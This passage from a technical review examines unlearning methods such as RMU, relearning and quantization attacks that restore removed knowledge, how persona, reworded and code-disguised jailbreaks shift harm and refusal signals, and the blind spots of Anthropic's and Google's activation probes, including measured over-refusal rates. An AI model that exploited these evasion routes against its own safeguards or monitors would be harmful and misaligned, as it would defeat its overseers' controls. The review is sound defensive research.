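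Here $t$ is a token, $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ is a large number. The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a single oversized, meaningless vector, which later layers can't process properly. The second term keeps the activations on other text as they were. An earlier version pushed activations towards a direction meant to represent a novice, but tests showed that a random direction worked equally well. RMU therefore doesn't need to find a direction that represents harm or ignorance.

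The text to forget was biology papers and cybersecurity documents. In Yi-34B, RMU cut accuracy on the hazardous biology questions from 75.3% to 30.7% and on the cybersecurity questions from 49.7% to 29.0%. Random guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%. The forgetting also spread to 122 biology questions that the researchers had withheld from the benchmark as too sensitive. Linear probes trained on the altered models' activations did only slightly better than chance.

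The small change in the MMLU average hides serious damage to neighbouring subjects. The altered models lost much of their introductory virology and computer security, although they kept college biology and computer science. The researchers also used RMU on three academic subjects that have nothing to do with harm:

| Subject removed | Accuracy on that subject | Related subject | Accuracy on the related subject |
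|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 56.7% to 27.8% | Jurisprudence | 71.3% to 37.0% |
| Physics | 38.8% to 27.0% | Mathematics | 34.6% to 29.2% |
| Economics | 60.2% to 27.3% | Econometrics | 45.6% to 41.2% |

Forgetting law nearly destroyed the model's knowledge of jurisprudence, so this kind of damage doesn't require any representation of harm. Overlap between subjects is enough. Suppose we want to shift a layer's output by $\delta$ when it receives the hazardous activation $h_f$. The smallest change to the weights that does this is

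$$\Delta W = \frac{\delta\, h_f^\top}{\|h_f\|^2}$$

For a harmless activation $h_b$ of the same length, the output then shifts by $\delta \cos(h_f, h_b)$. If the activation for a passage about vaccines has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the activation for one about enhancing a virus, the output for the vaccine passage shifts 90% as much.

The second term of the loss should correct for this, but the researchers used general Wikipedia text for it, which did little to protect the model's knowledge of virology. They had also collected harmless texts about biology and cybersecurity, but RMU worked less well with these, apparently because the model relearned what it was supposed to forget. Overlap in vocabulary can cause similar problems. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes unlearned models that give worse answers to harmless questions containing words from the forgotten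 text.

Zhang and colleagues also tested RMU, using harmful answers on many subjects instead of scientific papers on one subject. In Llama, RMU cut the success rate of manual jailbreaks on unseen requests to 0.5%. RMU can therefore spread forgetting across harmful answers or across a branch of science, depending on what the training examples have in common.

If a model produces harmful answers through a shared mechanism, a developer can use a few examples to suppress many kinds of them, but will have trouble suppressing only one kind. Disabling the mechanism also may not remove dangerous knowledge. The model probably stores a fact about how a virus enters a cell alongside other facts about viruses, whether that fact would help someone design a vaccine or a weapon. To remove such facts without damaging legitimate science, a developer has to distinguish between facts within the same subject,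 and a general concept of harm may not be enough to do that.

### Keeping the harmless uses of a concept

Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, measured how well unlearning makes these distinctions. They built 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless answers covering 68 concepts, such as encryption, social engineering and disinformation. They trained models on both halves of each pair, then tried to remove the harmful half. Their measure of success is

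$$\text{separation} = \text{helpfulness on harmless questions} - \text{harmfulness on harmful ones}$$

with both scores from 0 to 1. Llama-3.1-8B scored as follows:

| Version of the model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Trained on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Then unlearned with RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained on harmless answers and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
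| Trained on harmless answers only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

RMU was the best of four unlearning methods in this model, but it achieved only half the separation of a model that had never seen the harmful answers. Refusal training also beat every unlearning method. That comparison favours refusal training, which used all the harmful prompts, and the test included no jailbreaks. The result shows that the model can learn when to refuse, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the ability to cause harm.

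GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5 wrote the harmless ones, so the methods could have used differences in style to tell them apart, but they still separated the two poorly. The models had learned the harmful answers during recent fine-tuning, and the results may differ for knowledge from pretraining.

The concepts that were easiest to separate differed between models. Automation was among the best separated for three of the four methods in a small Qwen model, but among the worst for all four in Llama. RMU's separation in Qwen improved from 0.26 at 3 billion parameters to 0.53 at 32 billion. Pruning also isolated harmful output better in larger Qwen models.

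Other researchers have tried to protect the harmless uses directly. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes RMU for disturbing activations without regard to the features they contain. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, proposes a geometric solution. It collects a model's activations on harmless prompts from ConceptGuard and finds the directions $V$ that hold most of their squared length. It then blocks those directions from the weight update:

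$$\Delta W_{\text{safe}} = \Delta W\,(I - VV^\top)$$

If a harmless activation lies entirely within these directions, $(I - VV^\top)\,h_b = 0$ and the update has no effect on it. In the main tests, the directions cover 95% of the squared length, so the update can still affect a small part of each harmless activation.

With this method, the share of harmful requests that Qwen3.5-4B answered fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, and the model still answered every harmless one. But its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions only fell from 49.3% to 48.0%, so the method made the model refuse more but removed very little knowledge. In SmolLM3-3B, which rarely refused to begin with, the method had almost no effect on refusals. Granite-4.2-3B's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell from 38.4% to 28.1%, but its MMLU score also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%.

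The evidence that the projection helps is mixed. The models answered nearly all the harmless prompts before unlearning, and the measure counts only whether they answer, not how well. Ronchetti also trained a version of Qwen without the projection. When some prompts began with harmless examples, it complied with 1.25% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the version with the projection. Ronchetti attributes the lower figure to damage that stopped the model from processing the examples properly. The study does not compare the method with RMU.

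Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, leave the dangerous knowledge in the model. They continue a model's pretraining on biology papers, with a special token before each sentence that scores as hazardous. They then fine-tune it on hazardous questions to answer correctly when the token precedes the answer and to refuse without the token. The company running the model never supplies the token to the public.

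In Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below chance because refusals count as wrong answers. Average accuracy on biology, virology and non-scientific subjects fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. RMU did nearly as well, with 22.9% on the WMDP questions and 72.7% on the other average. Refusal training cut the two figures to 1.9% and 47.9%.

Marking had a clearer advantage over RMU when the model had to write its own answers. The RMU model mostly answered wrongly instead of refusing, and 13.8% of its replies to hazardous questions still contained usable dangerous details, compared with 6.9% after marking and 45.0% in the original model. But the marked model also refused 30% of ordinary virology questions, and in Llama-3.1-8B, marking cut the average score on ordinary subjects from 71.9% to 56.2%.

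Lee and colleagues then varied how many of the hazardous training answers were correct, from 30% to 100%. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge tended to be better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing virology questions, with a rank correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs. The correlation is moderate, and the researchers controlled the training answers, not how much knowledge each model retained. Still, it suggests that a model may need to know what a dangerous answer contains to refuse selectively, in which case erasing that knowledge could make over-refusal worse.

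### Relearning what a model has forgotten

If unlearning removes knowledge, the model should have to learn it again from scratch. *The WMDP Benchmark* reports that fine-tuning on cybersecurity documents restored an RMU model's performance, but those documents teach the subject, so the model may have relearned it from them. *BLADE* (2026) has the same limitation. It found that two newer unlearning methods became less effective after one more round of training on the facts about fictitious authors that they had removed.

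*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a better test. Researchers make a model unlearn a set of facts, fine-tune it on some of them and ask about the rest. The fine-tuning data doesn't contain the rest, so if the model can answer again, it must have kept those facts in some form. In earlier evaluations of this kind, fine-tuning recovered more than 88% of the knowledge that leading methods were meant to remove.

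*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes an experiment in which fine-tuning a model unlearned with RMU on as few as ten unrelated examples brought back most of its hazardous abilities. *KUDA* (2026) reports that storing the weights at lower precision can also recover forgotten information. Rounding can't teach a model anything, but it may cancel the small changes that unlearning made. For example, if unlearning moved a weight from 0.512 to 0.508, both values would round to 0.51.

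Some attacks don't change the weights. *The WMDP Benchmark* presented RMU as resistant to GCG because the attack failed after 2,500 steps on two prompts where it had succeeded in fewer than 50 before unlearning. But according to *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), a version of GCG adapted to unlearning can recover harmful behaviour that the ordinary version can't. Kale and Harris cite work showing that removing certain directions from the activations also largely reverses RMU.

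Newer methods may be harder to reverse. The method in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* left markedly less cybersecurity knowledge for an attacker to recover. Another approach trains the model so that small changes to its weights don't undo the unlearning, which also seems to help against jailbreaks. Ronchetti found no recovery after 100 steps of fine-tuning, but unlearning had made that model answer only about 24 fewer of 1,987 questions correctly, so there was little to recover.

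How much this matters depends on who has the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can prevent users from altering it, so suppression may be enough if it also withstands jailbreaks. Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it. The pruned models recovered after 30 harmful examples, which suggests that deleting weights doesn't solve the problem either.

Ten unrelated examples can't reteach a model hundreds of facts about pathogens, so the quick recovery must come from undoing something that blocked access to all of them. Unlearning may have created this shared block, because RMU pushes every hazardous passage towards the same random vector. If so, the block is not evidence that the original model grouped those facts together as harmful.

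## Jailbreaks and internal monitors

Unlearning changes a model's weights, but most jailbreaks change only the input. The model keeps its harm and refusal directions, so researchers can check which signal is missing when a jailbreak works. Using their clustering test, Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal was weak for jailbreaks overall, but the harm signal stayed strong for some kinds. In those cases, the model seems to still represent the request as harmful even though it doesn't refuse.

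### Which signal fails

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, made a similar comparison for three kinds of attack on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. One kind gives the model a persona, another rewords the request, and the third disguises it as a programming task. They measured harm at the last instruction token and refusal at a template token after it. They also measured both signals in the first 32 tokens of the reply, using directions computed from replies. In a late layer of Llama, the results were:

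| Input | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Both signals in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Persona | Strong | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewording | Negative | Present | Strong |
| Disguise as code | Near the harmless level | Near the harmless level | Moderate |

Chua and colleagues conclude that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction before the reply begins. The reworded requests don't fit this conclusion, because the model answered them even though the refusal direction was active. The pattern was also less clear in Qwen, where persona and reworded attacks had moderate to high readings on both directions.

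Some of these differences may come from the style of the prompts. Chua and colleagues computed the directions from AdvBench's harmful requests and ordinary prompts from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. A reworded request may resemble a conversation more than AdvBench's blunt commands, which would lower its harm reading even if the model still represents the request as harmful.

The readings from the replies need even more caution. Chua and colleagues take them as evidence that the model recognizes harmful content while writing it. But their harm direction for replies is a difference in means, so it could instead track the subject the model is writing about. They also plotted each kind of attack at the token where its signal peaked, which makes the signals look stronger. The main plot shows a moderately positive refusal signal for code-disguised attacks, but in their readings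 across all layers, that signal was negative in Llama's late layers.

### Training harm and refusal to move together

If an attack can suppress refusal while the harm signal stays strong, one remedy is to make the two signals rise and fall together. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models to do this. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosines between the model's activations and the harm and refusal directions. For harmful and harmless requests, the training minimizes

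$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $m$ is the level that both signals should reach on a harmful request. The same penalties apply to the start of the reply. Two further terms train the model to refuse harmful requests and keep its replies to harmless ones close to the original model's.

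Each signal has its own penalty, so the loss doesn't directly require one to follow the other. Any link between them has to come from the same examples raising or lowering both. A link did form, at least geometrically. The cosine between the harm and refusal directions rose sharply in the trained layers and stayed higher in the layers after them.

Chua and colleagues then tested the models with four kinds of attack, two benchmarks of over-refusal, and five of general ability. The table gives the average success rate of the attacks, the share of safe XSTest prompts the models refused, and the average ability score. "Refusal training" means ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

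| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Safe prompts refused | Ability (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 43.0% | 10.9% | 0.668 |
| Llama, refusal training | 15.7% | 23.9% | 0.647 |
| Llama, HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 0.670 |
| Qwen, original | 63.2% | 9.1% | 0.714 |
| Qwen, refusal training | 25.7% | 33.9% | 0.630 |
| Qwen, HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 0.717 |

HARC made both models much safer with no loss of average ability, and it reduced over-refusal on XSTest. On the second over-refusal benchmark, refusals fell in Qwen and rose from 7.4% to 8.1% in Llama. Some of the other methods that Chua and colleagues tested blocked more attacks but had serious drawbacks. One let through only 1.9% of attacks on Qwen but made it refuse every safe prompt.

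The comparison with refusal training doesn't isolate the effect of linking the signals. HARC also includes the term that keeps harmless replies close to the original model's. Chua and colleagues weighted this term most heavily, and ordinary refusal training lacks it. It could explain much of HARC's advantage in over-refusal and ability.

Code-disguised attacks were the hardest to stop. Their success rate fell only from 35% to 29% in Llama and from 42% to 34% in Qwen. No other kind of attack succeeded more than 6% of the time in Llama or 14% in Qwen. This fits the readings, because the training strengthens existing signals and code-disguised requests produce hardly any. The improvement was larger in Llama-3.1-70B, where the rate fell from 69% to 24%.

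Chua and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to get around HARC. They found that someone with access to the weights could undo HARC by fine-tuning the model on about 160 harmful examples. They attribute this to how little HARC changes the model, which they say is also why it preserves general ability.

### Conversations that become harmful gradually

A user can also spread a harmful request over several messages, none of which looks very harmful alone. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, studied three automated methods that do this on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They computed harm directions from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless goals on the same topics. Some directions came from the goals alone and others from the last turn of a whole conversation, and all were tested on conversations about other goals.

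Harmful conversations became easier to distinguish from harmless ones as they went on, especially in the middle and late layers. The signal was clearest with the full history, and generally weaker with only the latest message or with the whole conversation put into a single message. The division into turns therefore seems to matter as well as the words. Directions derived from single requests were less reliable than those derived from complete conversations, which may be one reason monitors trained on single requests do worse on long exchanges.

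The directions transferred only partly between attack methods, and each generally worked best on conversations from its own method. Cosine similarities between directions from different methods were low to moderate. Two of the methods gave fairly similar directions, while the third method's direction was closer to orthogonal to both. Husieva and Alvarez suggest that the attacks take different routes through a shared region of harm. However, writing style also varied by method, which may explain some of the difference between directions.

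The refusal-related signal was weaker and less stable than the harm signal, and the two had a low cosine similarity. But Husieva and Alvarez computed the refusal-related signal from successful and failed attacks, and an attack can fail without a refusal, for example because the reply is too vague. Both groups also consist of harmful conversations, so they may differ less from each other than harmful and harmless conversations do. The weak signal is therefore limited evidence about how the models represent refusal.

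Husieva and Alvarez conclude that these attacks don't work by hiding harm from the model. But their measurements are correlational, and separability may rise because later messages state the harmful goal more openly. The test goals also weren't matched by topic. The harmful ones include instructions for weapons and fraud, while the harmless ones include why Napoleon invaded Russia, so a direction for dangerous subject matter could separate them well.

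Husieva and Alvarez also cite an earlier study of five hand-built conversations with one Llama model that found nearly the opposite. As those conversations went on, the model's activations on its own replies moved towards the harmless region. Husieva and Alvarez measured activations on the user's messages instead, so both findings could be correct. A gradual attack might produce a clear harm signal on the user's messages and a weak one on the model's replies.

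### Reading the harm signal directly

Siu and colleagues found that a model can lose much of its refusal of one kind of content while still refusing others. A monitor that doesn't depend on refusal could catch such failures. Latent Guard, built by Zhao and colleagues, checks whether a request's activation at the last instruction token is closer to the cluster for harmful requests or the one for harmless requests. If the request looks harmful, the system can cut off the reply.

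Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a separate moderation model with 8 billion parameters, on successful jailbreaks. With Qwen2, Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of the prompts that used persuasion, while Llama Guard 3 correctly classified 17.8%. The two were closer on other kinds of jailbreak. Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused.

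Latent Guard still misses one in four persuasive requests. It may do much worse on code-disguised requests, which had almost no harm signal at the one token it reads in Chua and colleagues' experiments. Because it reads only that token, its accuracy could also depend partly on how requests end, a problem Chang and colleagues found in small models.

### Anthropic's probes

AI companies already use activation probes in their products. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation, whereas checking every conversation with a second language model adds a lot.

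Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations throughout each exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier built from a smaller Claude model. The final score gives the two nearly equal weight:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

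Training such a probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may open with the same innocent question as a harmless one, and a simple probe would learn to give that question a 50% chance of being harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and weighted the training loss towards high-scoring passages:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\mathcal{L}_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

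Here $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score at token $t$, and $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the error at that token. The probe can score the opening as harmless without adding much error, as long as it gives a high score once the harmful part appears.

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Some of the flagged requests may have been real attacks, so the 0.05% isn't a false-positive rate. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1%.

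Paid testers made around 198,000 attempts to break the system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness and no single jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions. An older system had 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, we would expect 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, with roughly a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The new system is probably more robust, but the count alone is modest evidence of that.

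Tested on about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, an earlier probe on Claude Sonnet 4 missed roughly 1.4% of successful attacks when set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The attackers hadn't been trying to fool that probe, so it might miss more attacks from people who were. In earlier work on monitors that use little compute, Anthropic advised testing against attackers who adapt before relying on such figures.

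The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. It may respond partly to dangerous subject matter, as harm directions did in Schwarz's matched requests.

### Google's probes

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give a fuller account of errors. Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and the work informed the probes that Google DeepMind has deployed in Gemini. They compared a simple linear probe with a small neural network, which they selected for further study, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a classifier. The figures come from test sets:

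| Error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless requests flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Legitimate security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Security conversations of several turns | 8.20% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Very long requests | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short requests | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
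| Very long requests | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Conversations of several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks reworded by another model | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The linear probe missed nearly every attack in very long requests because it averages its scores over all the tokens. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 5 each and all the others score −1. The average is 2 in a request of 200 tokens, but about −0.999 in one of 900,000, almost the same as the −1 a harmless request would get. The selected probe instead takes the highest score from any short stretch of text. This finds the harmful passage, but a long harmless request is also more likely to contain a stretch that scores high by chance. One such design missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of the long harmless requests.

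Even the selected probe missed about a quarter of attacks spread over several turns and more than 40% of attacks reworded by another model. This is partly because Kramár and colleagues set the threshold by counting a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times worse than a missed attack. When the 8% of requests where the probe was least certain were passed to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors overall than either did alone, though the margins of error were wide.

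### One detector for each domain

Anthropic's published probe covers weapons and Google's covers cyberattacks. Neither company describes a general harm detector. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fortune (2026) reported that the company was adding probes to flag misuse in real time, and Cyber Security News reported six for cybersecurity alone.

A company may want separate detectors for these harms even if the model represents them as one concept, because it has separate rules for each domain, different tolerances for false alarms, or good training data for only some kinds of harm. For example, the classifiers for Claude Fable 5, a later model, sort cyber requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use, with a different response to each, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Anthropic says prohibited uses have little direct defensive benefit, are overtly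 criminal or contribute to very serious harm. These categories reflect a policy about which risks to accept, and a model could represent all four with one direction or with many.

Running the weapons probe on requests for cyberattacks would be more informative. If it flagged many of them but few ordinary programming requests, the two domains would probably share a harm signal. If it flagged none, the domains might still share a signal that the probe had learned not to use, because detecting requests in one domain doesn't require it.

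### When both safeguards fail

A monitor is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the refusal mechanism. The chance that an attack gets past both is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{refusal fails}) \times P(\text{monitor misses} \mid \text{refusal fails})$$

Suppose refusal fails on 10% of attacks and the monitor misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, 2% of attacks get through. If the monitor misses every attack that refusal misses, 10% get through and the monitor adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues saw the benefit of combining detectors that make different mistakes. The scores from their probe and a separate classifier agreed less than the scores from two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks.

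Because a model has separate harm and refusal signals, a monitor that reads the harm signal can still catch a request when a persona suppresses refusal but leaves the harm signal strong. But reworded requests had a negative harm reading in Llama, so the same monitor would miss them even when the refusal signal was present.

Linking the harm and refusal signals, as HARC does, should make refusal fail less often, but a harm monitor may then add less protection. If the tests used equal numbers of each kind of attack, code-disguised requests made up about three-quarters of the attacks that still worked on Llama after HARC. Those requests had weak harm and refusal signals before the reply, so a monitor that reads only the request would probably miss many of them. Anthropic's probe also reads the reply, where Chua and colleagues found at least a moderate harm signal for all three kinds of attack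 they examined.
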